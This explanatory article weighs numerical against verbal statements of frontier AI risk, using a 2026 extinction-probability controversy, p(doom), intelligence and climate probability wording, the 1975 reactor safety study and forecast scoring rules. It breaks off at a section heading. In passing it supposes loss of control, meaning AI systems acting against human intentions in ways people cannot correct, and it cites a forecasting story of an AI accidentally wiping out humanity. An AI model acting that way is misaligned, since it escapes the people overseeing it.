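# Numbers, bands or words: quantitative and qualitative risk assessment for frontier AI

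## What it means to state an AI risk in numbers, categories or words

Risk assessment for frontier AI means judging what harm the most capable general-purpose AI systems could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Assessors state their conclusions in different forms. A quantitative estimate gives a numerical likelihood and a numerical amount of harm, ideally with the uncertainty around both. A qualitative estimate uses words or unnumbered categories, such as "low" or "severe". A semi-quantitative estimate places the risk on a numbered or ranked scale whose steps stand for ranges or judgments. Specialists had long disagreed over which form suits AI, and the general public learned of the disagreement in September 2026 through a single percentage.

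### "More than 10%"

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave in accordance with human goals and values), replied that Coxon was right: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put his personal estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considered the risk from existing models low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026). The BBC, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More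 Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), pointed out that he did not explain how the deaths would come about.

Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). Forlini found the warning too vague to act on. Many people took Hubinger's reply for either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The writer Cal Newport treated it as a threat in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*.

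Reporters and commentators also altered the claim as they repeated it. Hubinger had given an event (the death of all humans), a deadline (about September 2036) and a lower bound on the probability ("more than 10%", which covers both 11% and 90%). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changed the deadline to 2030, Coxon's date. Maxwell's article dropped the "more than" and added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in the post. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* attributed to the company a belief that AI could kill everyone within a decade, although Hubinger had given the decade only with his personal figure. A forecaster could reasonably give each version a different probability.

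The event being estimated can vary too. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, on "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall's *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) asks which outcomes are similarly bad. People in the field call such an estimate p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", so nobody can tell from the two figures whether he is more pessimistic than Hubinger.

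Even when the event and the date are fixed, speakers and listeners may take the percentage to mean different things. Axios observed that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear something closer to an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes ends in catastrophe. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, attributes this gap to the probabilities most people are used to. Rain forecasts, surgical odds and polls come from established procedures, so listeners assume that an expert's figure does too. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was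 sincere. Valentine considers replacing the number with a phrase such as "a small but serious chance", but concedes that the listener then loses the actual estimate.

### Three questions and an average

A standard definition of risk makes it easier to see what Hubinger's statement contained. In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed that describing a risk means answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, carry this definition over to AI. The answer to the first question is a scenario, a causal story that runs from a source of danger to a defined harm. A full description of a risk is then a list of triplets,

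(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …

where each s is a scenario, p its probability and x the size of the harm. Hubinger supplied a bound on one probability and the largest possible harm to human life, and left the scenario blank.

Risk management standards define "risk" differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the general standard ISO 31000 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, so it can include gains, while the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 limits it to the probability and severity of harm. The paper gives priority to the safety standard for frontier AI, and the dispute over numbers and words concerns risk in that narrower sense.

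Expected harm compresses the list into one number. Multiply the harm in each scenario by its probability and add the results:

expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

The scenarios must not overlap, or the sum counts some harm twice. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), for example, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is 0.001 times the world population of a little over eight billion. The calculation works only if the cut is a tenth of a percentage point, say from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of its size, to 9.99%, would save a tenth as many lives.

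Very different prospects can also have the same expected harm. A 10% chance that everyone dies comes to roughly 800 million expected deaths, the same as the certain death of 800 million people. Many people would not regard these as equally bad, partly because humanity is certain to survive the second.

### One risk, stated three ways

Suppose criminals use an AI model to help them break into hospital computer systems and demand ransom. All figures in this example are invented.

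An assessor describing a risk in words might write, "Criminals will probably use the model to extort hospitals, and losses in a bad year could be serious." Anyone can follow that, though two readers may have quite different amounts of loss in mind.

The same assessor could place the risk on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood categories against severity categories with a rating in each cell. Extortion of hospitals might go in the cell for likelihood 4 out of 5 and severity 3 out of 5, rated "high". Touzet and colleagues give the British government's National Risk Register as their example of the semi-quantitative approach. The register uses such a grid to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

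The quantitative version is a probability distribution over annual losses. A real distribution would usually be a smooth curve, but five possible outcomes are enough to illustrate the idea.

| Loss in one year | Probability | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $0 |
| $10 million | 30% | $3 million |
| $50 million | 15% | $7.5 million |
| $200 million | 4% | $8 million |
| $2 billion | 1% | $20 million |
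| All outcomes | 100% | $38.5 million |

An insurer could start to set a premium from this table, and a hospital regulator could read off a 5% chance that losses exceed $100 million. Neither could do so from the sentence or the cell. More than half of the expected loss comes from the bottom row, the one-in-a-hundred year, which an assessor thinking about a typical bad year could easily leave out. That row is also the hardest to fill in. If no AI-assisted attack has ever cost $2 billion, the assessor cannot get the 1% by counting past cases, which raises the question of what kind of probability it is.

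### What the probability is a probability of

A probability can be understood as a long-run frequency, the share of times an outcome occurs when the same situation repeats. Draws from an urn of colored balls are the textbook case, and the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on a century of flights, come close. A probability can also be understood as a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly a person expects something given what they know. Someone with a 10% degree of belief in an event would consider $1 a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if the event happens. Degrees of belief apply to events that can happen only once. Scott Alexander defends this use in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, with examples that include a landing on Mars before 2050 and the destruction of humanity by AI this century. Hubinger's figure can only be a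 degree of belief, since there is no run of comparable decades in which to count extinctions. The ticket example fails for human extinction, however, because no one would be alive to collect the payment. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, agrees that Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, but objects that the public mistakes it for an expert measurement.

A second distinction is between uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Research can reduce lack of knowledge, but even an analyst who knew everything about the criminals and the hospitals could not predict which year would be the bad one. The 1% in the bottom row of the table could come from either source. Losses of $2 billion might strike at random, about once a century, or the analyst might see a 1% chance that the model has an undiscovered ability that would cause a $2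 billion loss every year. The probability of a loss next year is the same in both cases. Over ten years, random strikes give a 9.6% chance of at least one such loss, while the hidden ability still gives 1%, but would cause ten losses if it is real. The expected loss over the decade is $200 million either way. Testing the model could settle whether it has the hidden ability, but would barely reduce the uncertainty about random losses. Touzet and colleagues think lack of knowledge is the larger part of the uncertainty for advanced AI. Historical data are scarce, outside researchers often have no access to the models' inner workings, and developers have no complete blueprint of their systems because they train them on data instead of designing them part by part.

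Estimates of extinction risk have the same ambiguity. One person might say 10% because they think of superintelligence as a gamble that goes wrong one time in ten, however well anyone understands it. Another might say 10% because they think alignment will prove either manageable or hopeless, with a one in ten chance that it is hopeless. Research that settled whether alignment is manageable would move the second person's estimate to nearly 0% or nearly 100%, but leave the first person's about the same.

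### Capability is not harm

Much of the evidence about AI risk comes from tests of what models can do. Touzet and colleagues insist that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk itself, so a test score is only one input to a risk estimate. The estimate itself has to be in units of likelihood and harm. They found in 2025 that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly reported such inputs without going on to estimate likelihood and harm.

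In the hospital example, the damage depends on more than what the model can do. Suppose tests find that the model raises an unskilled attacker's chance of success from 5% to 10% per attempt. The 5% is the baseline, the risk without AI assistance, and the added five percentage points are the uplift. The same model adds one successful attack a year if unskilled attackers make 20 attempts, and 100 if they make 2,000. The damage also depends on whether the hospitals keep backups and how fast they can restore them. Benthall organizes these factors with a common formula, in which risk is the product of the hazard's probability, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed. He complains that people in the extinction debate name the hazard only as "AI", which is too vague for the formula.

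AI companies nonetheless base much of their safety policy on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards, partly because abilities are easier to test than harms. But tests of today's abilities provide only indirect evidence about a claim like Hubinger's. He called the risk from current models low, so his estimate depends on what future models will be able to do and what would happen as a result.

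### The positions

Those who favor explicit numbers want the probability and the harm stated even when both are uncertain, so that others can compare risks and revise the estimates as evidence comes in. Gold grants that probabilities help people compare and revise their own beliefs, but wants AI researchers to warn the public about unprecedented catastrophes without giving a figure. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Critics in this second camp reject numbers for catastrophe in particular and can accept them for aviation or the weather.

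Others start with a scenario. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that trading estimates is a good way to begin serious conversations about AI, and argues that even an accurate forecast may not show a planner what the future will look like. Users of risk matrices and risk bands (ranges of likelihood or harm, often a factor of ten wide) accept a coarser answer than a single figure in the hope that the evidence can support it.

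Advocates of prohibition would forbid certain outcomes or technologies without first establishing how likely harm is. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, has proposed a ban on superintelligence. A milder version is the deterministic requirement, a rule that a specified event must be prevented or withstood whatever its probability. Few people hold only one of these positions. Touzet and colleagues want both quantified scenarios and firm guarantees against the worst events, a combination they found in all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and finance.

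## The case for stating explicit probabilities

People who want AI risks stated in numbers usually begin by objecting that words are too vague. Molly Hickman, who has worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, points out that people who refuse to give a probability still make forecasts when they call a risk "negligible" or "very unlikely", and others have to guess how unlikely they mean. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, argues in several papers, including one by Touzet and colleagues, that companies should estimate likelihood and harm in figures so that regulators can compare the results with limits in the same units. Psychologists and intelligence officers began testing the objection to vague words long before anyone applied it to AI.

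### What people hear in "likely"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that approved the estimate. They had all agreed to the wording, but the odds they had in mind ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

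David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts put a percentage on each of 41 expressions, and the policy officers did the same for a shorter list. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" and "likely" easily met this standard, at around 70–75%. "Possibly" did not, and neither did "serious possibility", which drew answers from 25% to 95%. Sixteen of the 41 expressions reached a consensus, so not all such words are vague, at least among people who use them for a living. But the policy officers, for whom analysts write, consistently read the expressions as less probable than the analysts did.

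The general public does worse. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, defines its probability words numerically, with "very likely" meaning above 90% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, another could open the panel's table of definitions, and two more saw a numerical range beside each word, either the official range or a narrower one. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Putting numbers in the text reduced the share of best guesses outside the official range only from 53% to 41%, so many readers evidently kept their own sense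 of a word even with its definition in front of them. With numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, still well above the official 10%.

Budescu and other colleagues later found that people in 24 countries also read the panel's phrases as closer to 50% than it intended. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that the public, on average, read "very likely" as 62% and "very unlikely" as 41%. Those averages are only 21 points apart, although the panel uses the first phrase for a near-certainty and the second for a remote chance.

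In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a larger test with 924 participants and sentences from American intelligence reports. They measured how far each participant's range for a word overlapped with the official one. Someone who reads "very unlikely" as 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, scores 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the official range in brackets after the word. Neither a link to a table of definitions nor a pop-up improved the overlap substantially. In Budescu's international study, readers opened a table of definitions only one time in eight.

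All these experiments test whether readers understand the estimate the writer intended, not whether the estimate was any good. The official meanings were also ranges, so the results favor putting a range beside a word over using the word alone, but do not particularly support single figures.

Kent drew up a scale that tied a few phrases to odds. Colleagues he called "poets" resisted it, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". But he assigned no odds to "possible", which he wanted used, without any adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Someone who accepts everything Kent wrote about "likely" could still call an AI catastrophe "possible" in this sense.

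### Assumptions, disagreements and errors

SaferAI's first argument for numbers is that other people can audit them. OpenAI, for example, has set one capability threshold at the point where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A reviewer cannot tell from this how many attacks or deaths OpenAI expects on either side of the line. An estimate of deaths would need separate figures for attempts, success rates and deaths per attack, and the reviewer could challenge each one, as SaferAI invites critics to do with its own models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. When companies set thresholds without showing this kind of reasoning, according to SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, outsiders have "nothing to pushback against".

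Hickman unintentionally provides a good example of an audit. Suppose one person puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million, and another puts it at 10%. A cyberattack that relies on AI then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and now raises the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises the estimate of catastrophe only to 10.2%.

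Only the second person's figures are consistent. A 1% chance of an attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the attack leads to catastrophe already come to one in 100,000 (0.01 × 0.001), ten times the total the first person started with. If the first person had gone from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely" instead, nobody could have caught the mistake.

Hickman wanted to show that numbers reveal where people disagree. Her two characters differ about the catastrophe partly because they expect different things to happen in the next few years, and they will find out who was right about those. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also lists identifying "sources of disagreement" among the benefits of numbers. Sometimes numbers show that people disagree very little. An intelligence analyst once argued for months with a colleague about whether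 a source was probably genuine or probably under hostile control. When they put numbers on it, each claimed only "at least" a 51% chance of being right, and the argument stopped.

In other cases, stating probabilities shows that people are arguing about the wrong thing. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes a conversation that SaferAI's staff often encountered. One person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak because a certain scenario could kill more than a million people and is "quite likely". The other puts the chance at about 5% and finds that acceptable, since holding back AI seems at least as risky. Part of their disagreement is about how much risk to accept, which no test of the model can resolve. A 5% chance of a million deaths is 50,000 expected deaths, and a company that accepts this would have to defend it openly.

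Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues object to predictions that a risk will grow "significantly" because such predictions are "much harder to falsify". If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten, and the yearly totals barely move, its builders know the model needs fixing. They would still have to work out whether AI helped attackers less than expected or defenders improved at the same time. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI.

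Their example concerns an amount of damage, and probabilities are harder to refute. If humanity is still here in September 2036, that won't show whether Hubinger's "more than 10%" was right. Evaluators can check probabilities only across many forecasts, by seeing whether events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. There will never be a set of extinctions to check in this way. Hickman instead proposes judging people by their forecasts on nearer-term questions. On this view, someone whom AI progress has repeatedly surprised deserves less trust about where it leads.

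Hickman defends forecasts in reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider probabilities of AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy. She cites a question that Metaculus opened in December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. On the day of the 45% estimate, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", a phrase Kent had tried to ban. An official who followed the forecasts could see roughly how much the danger was growing.

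This is one success, on a question that was resolved within three months, so it lends little support to forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe. But Hickman thinks forecasting exercises help policymakers mainly by identifying events that would come before a catastrophe, such as a Chinese seizure of Taiwan's chip industry, and how much each event should change their estimate. She does not ask them to rely on the headline figure. "The details of the distribution of p(doom) forecasts are less important," she writes. Her position is easier to defend than the claim that anyone knows the probability of extinction, and it makes numbers a supplement to scenarios.

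### What a safeguard is worth

Regulators need numbers to set enforceable limits on risk. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to happen less than once per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 114,155 years to reach a billion hours. A numerical limit also shows how much risk the regulator tolerates. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Readers can calculate from this that 400 reactors that only just met the benchmark would produce about one such accident every 25 years, which they could not work out from a phrase like "extremely remote".

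Costs are the other reason. "Scenarios without estimation cannot support real decision-making trade-offs," write Touzet and colleagues. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance, p, of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. On average it prevents half of p times $1 trillion in losses each year, so it pays for itself if

½ × p × $1 trillion > $1 billion, or p > 0.2%.

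A government that rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%, even if no official has written down a figure. Advocates conclude that such decisions always assume a probability, and the only choice is whether to state it. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that AI companies likewise pick "an implicit quantitative risk tolerance" whenever they set a capability threshold.

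Officials' decision about the safeguard is only loose evidence of how probable they think disaster is. If they think the safeguard would cut the chance of disaster by only a tenth, the break-even point rises to 1%, and they can refuse it while believing the chance is 0.5%. They may have a better use for the money. The formula also treats a $1 trillion loss as exactly a thousand times as bad as a $1 billion loss, but a country that fears ruin should pay for protection at lower probabilities. An observer can therefore infer the probability from a refusal only by knowing the officials' other beliefs and their values.

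It may reveal even less, because people often have no single probability in mind. "Practically all human probability judgments are imprecise," according to *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning*. An official might be unable to narrow the chance of disaster further than 0.05% to 1%. The safeguard would then prevent between $250 million and $5 billion in expected losses a year for its $1 billion. Because the range includes the break-even point of 0.2%, it doesn't show whether the safeguard is worth its cost. The decision then depends on how cautious the official is and on whether the burden of proof falls on those who want the safeguard or those who would pay for it.

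Advocates can answer that the range is worth stating too. Touzet and colleagues argue that numbers let assessors attach confidence levels to their estimates and decide where more research would help most. Suppose the official considers 0.05% and 1% equally likely to be the true figure. The average is 0.525%, which favors buying the safeguard, but the purchase would have an even chance of wasting $750 million a year. Research that revealed the true figure would therefore be worth up to $375 million a year. No one could calculate that value from the phrase "highly uncertain". But the calculation needs the equal weights, and an official who can offer only a range may have no grounds for them. Touzet and colleagues also warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give figures too much weight, especially when they look precise.

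Still, many ranges fall entirely above or below the break-even point. On these assumptions, someone who thinks the chance is between 1% and 20% should buy the safeguard, and someone sure that it is below 0.1% should not. Neither needs a single figure to decide. It often makes sense to work out the break-even point first, because judging whether the chance is above or below it is easier than estimating the chance itself.

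### The reactor study of 1975

SaferAI expects the first numerical estimates of AI risk to be poor, but argues that nuclear engineers also started with poor estimates and learned a great deal from making them.

Until the mid-1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied on physical barriers to contain any accident. In 1966 experts realized that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the containment building. Officials then had to argue that a disaster was improbable rather than impossible, but the available estimates varied widely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two from the 1960s. One allowed for a major accident as often as once in 500 years of operation, while the other put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. General Electric later claimed that the chance of a reactor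 failing to shut down when needed was less than one in 400 trillion, while other experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, complained of "fake probabilities".

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to do better. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failed valves, pumps and power supplies that could cause it. If analysts know how often each part fails, they can calculate the probability of the accident. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, published the report, WASH-1400, in 1975. The accompanying press release described nuclear plants as "about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents" than other human activities.

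Critics attacked WASH-1400's data, calculations and reassuring executive summary. An outside review group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable, in a statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The same statement supported wider use of the study's method. Two months later an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. WASH-1400 had said that small coolant leaks and operator error contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). After the accident, regulators returned to the method.

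Advocates of numbers can fairly claim that trying to calculate the risk taught engineers something important. Until then regulators had concentrated on dramatic failures, and engineers needed at least a rough idea of how often each kind of failure happens to see that small leaks may matter more. The work also forced plant operators to write down assumptions that nobody had spelled out before. But Three Mile Island did not vindicate the study's figure for overall risk, which the NRC had just disowned and which a single accident could not have confirmed anyway. The useful part was its account of how accidents unfold. The warning about small failures did not depend entirely on the study's arithmetic either, since Wellock notes that General Electric had made a similar point in the 1960s, while arguing for a more probabilistic approach.

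Reactor regulators in 1966, like AI regulators today, had mostly qualitative rules for a disaster that had not happened. Before Rasmussen's study began, Hanauer said he did not yet trust probability analysis. He wanted assurance that analysts had considered every way a reactor could fail, that their model matched the failures that would occur, and that they had adequate data on failure rates. Rasmussen's team could make progress on all three because engineers had designed every part of a reactor, and pumps and valves fail often enough to provide data on failure rates. AI developers have no comparable list of parts because they train their models instead of designing them.

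AI risks can also involve opponents who learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of attackers whose first 100 phishing attempts fail and who use what they learned to design the 101st. An analyst who treated the attempts as independent, like repeated tests of a valve, would underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. AI companies also replace their models within months, whereas reactors of similar design run for decades, so analysts may learn little about one model from data on the previous one. Even with reactors, Wellock writes, confirming the AEC's target of one in ten million for a single type of accident would have taken generations of operating experience.

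The comparison fits some AI risks better than others. Cybercrime has known attack steps, past incidents and losses in dollars, so analysts can build something like a fault tree and check parts of it. They have much less to count for loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct, and SaferAI's own researchers are taking a more qualitative approach to it. The NRC still combines numerical probabilities with qualitative engineering judgment.

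## The case that probabilities of AI catastrophe are false precision

Some critics of quantitative risk assessment think nobody should give governments a probability of AI catastrophe. They accuse forecasters of false precision, which means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. The accusation can apply even to a figure as loose as Hubinger's "more than 10%", because that figure rules out 1%, and the critics doubt that anyone has the evidence to do that.

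Narayanan and Kapoor, the two computer scientists Hickman was replying to, make the most detailed case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that people can sensibly assign probabilities to unique events. They object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction, but not to academics or companies making them. A forecaster can try to convince a skeptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgment, and they argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

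### Past cases, theory and judgment

Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer prices a driver's policy by looking at accidents among similar drivers, perhaps those of the same age in the same city. This set of past cases is called a reference class. There is never a single correct one, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%, which is good enough for an insurer. The choice is harder in politics. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters, noted that one could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

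People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They admit that AI differs from the Greek case only in degree. AI arguably has too many reference classes, and they lead to very different estimates. Someone who counts the inventions that have wiped out humanity gets zero out of thousands, while someone who counts species that met a more capable competitor gets a much higher rate. More counting can't settle which of the two to use.

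A forecaster with a reliable theory can estimate a probability without past cases. In a story that Narayanan and Kapoor retell, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Scientists can do something similar for asteroids by combining theory with observation. They extrapolate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have recorded, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Even then, the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid.

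AI researchers have nothing comparable to the asteroid calculation. Some estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this far shakier, and it also leaves out loss of control. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead classifies the ways humanity could survive advanced AI and derives rough estimates of p(doom) from the classification. This helps show what someone with a low estimate must believe. But someone still has to judge how likely each survival story is, so Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the estimates are only as good as those judgments.

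That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a subjective estimate still needs support from past cases or a theory, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. They point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower ones from skilled forecasters, even after months of trying to persuade each other. The participants' written reasons contained stories rather than models. In one story, an AI cools the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity. Even a better model would leave some guesswork, because no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong.

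When forecasters disagree this much, many of them must be badly wrong. Some may be roughly right, but an outsider needs a way to tell which ones to believe.

### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and users who stand to lose could ask for the reason, and a forecaster's 10% risk estimate is a weak reason if the forecaster can't explain how they arrived at it.

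This objection is strong against bare numbers but weaker against the restrictions themselves, because their supporters can offer an argument about how control might fail, which the public can examine without a percentage.

Unreliable estimates are no reason to assume that the risk is low, because if nobody can estimate it, nobody knows that it is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor nonetheless advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and they predict that such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. That prediction has no reference class behind it either. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and a reader commenting on their essay asked why the policies should not also have to do some good if the risk is high. They compare extinction forecasts to an announcement, made without evidence, that aliens will probably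 land within ten years, which nobody would take seriously. But if astronomers spotted an alien ship approaching, governments would surely prepare, even with no reference class and no theory of how the aliens behave.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but set aside reasons they might underestimate it in a footnote. They argue that the burden of proof falls on those who cite high estimates, because activists use such estimates to justify limits on freedom. This is a political principle, so one can accept it and still think the danger is large. It is also open to dispute, because people whom AI companies expose to danger without their consent have a claim on the government too.

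Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of lives lost. Extinction would kill so many people that even a 1% chance of it seems to justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development. Counting people not yet born makes the expected loss even larger. Benthall, a critic of these arguments, notes that the value at stake would then be all human life until the sun burns out. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists.

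Gowers did a multiplication of this kind when explaining why mathematicians should work on AI safety. He valued a 0.1% cut in the risk at eight million lives, though he had no evidence that mathematicians could achieve such a cut and describes himself as far too uncertain to defend any particular view of the risk. But his conclusion barely depends on the figure. If the true cut were a thousand times smaller, he would still expect it to save about 8,000 lives, in return for some mathematicians' time. A guess that justifies a small precaution can still be far too weak to justify halting an industry, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent guesses from being used that way.

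Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic, which implies a ceiling of about 0.015%. Khan's remark illustrates their complaint that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. It also supports the case for using numbers, since nobody could have spotted the problem if she had called the risk "small".

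### How to score a forecaster

People who cannot explain their judgments can still earn trust through a track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this works well in geopolitics. Researchers compile such records with scoring rules, which grade forecasts against what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, here ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36, and closer to zero is better.

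Both rules reward honesty. Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster reports q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. For rare events, this term can be tiny even when the forecast is many times too high. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million overstates the danger ten-thousandfold, but their expected penalty is only about 0.01², or 0.0001, per question. Luck on everyday questions easily outweighs so small a penalty, so a forecaster could have an excellent record overall and still exaggerate every rare disaster.

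Underestimates can receive far larger penalties. Under the logarithmic rule, anyone who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinitely bad score. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasters who are unsure will lean toward the high end of their range. They add in a footnote that, more exactly, the rule rewards reporting the average of the range. The average can be far above the middle value. If a forecaster considers 0.001%, 0.1% and 10% equally likely to be the true chance, the middle value is 0.1% and the average is about 3.4%. But an official who wants to calculate expected harm needs the average, so a forecaster who reports it is not exaggerating the risk.

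The infinite penalty also loses its force for human extinction. Nobody who said 0% would ever have to face it.

### A trillion forecasts or a hundred thousand

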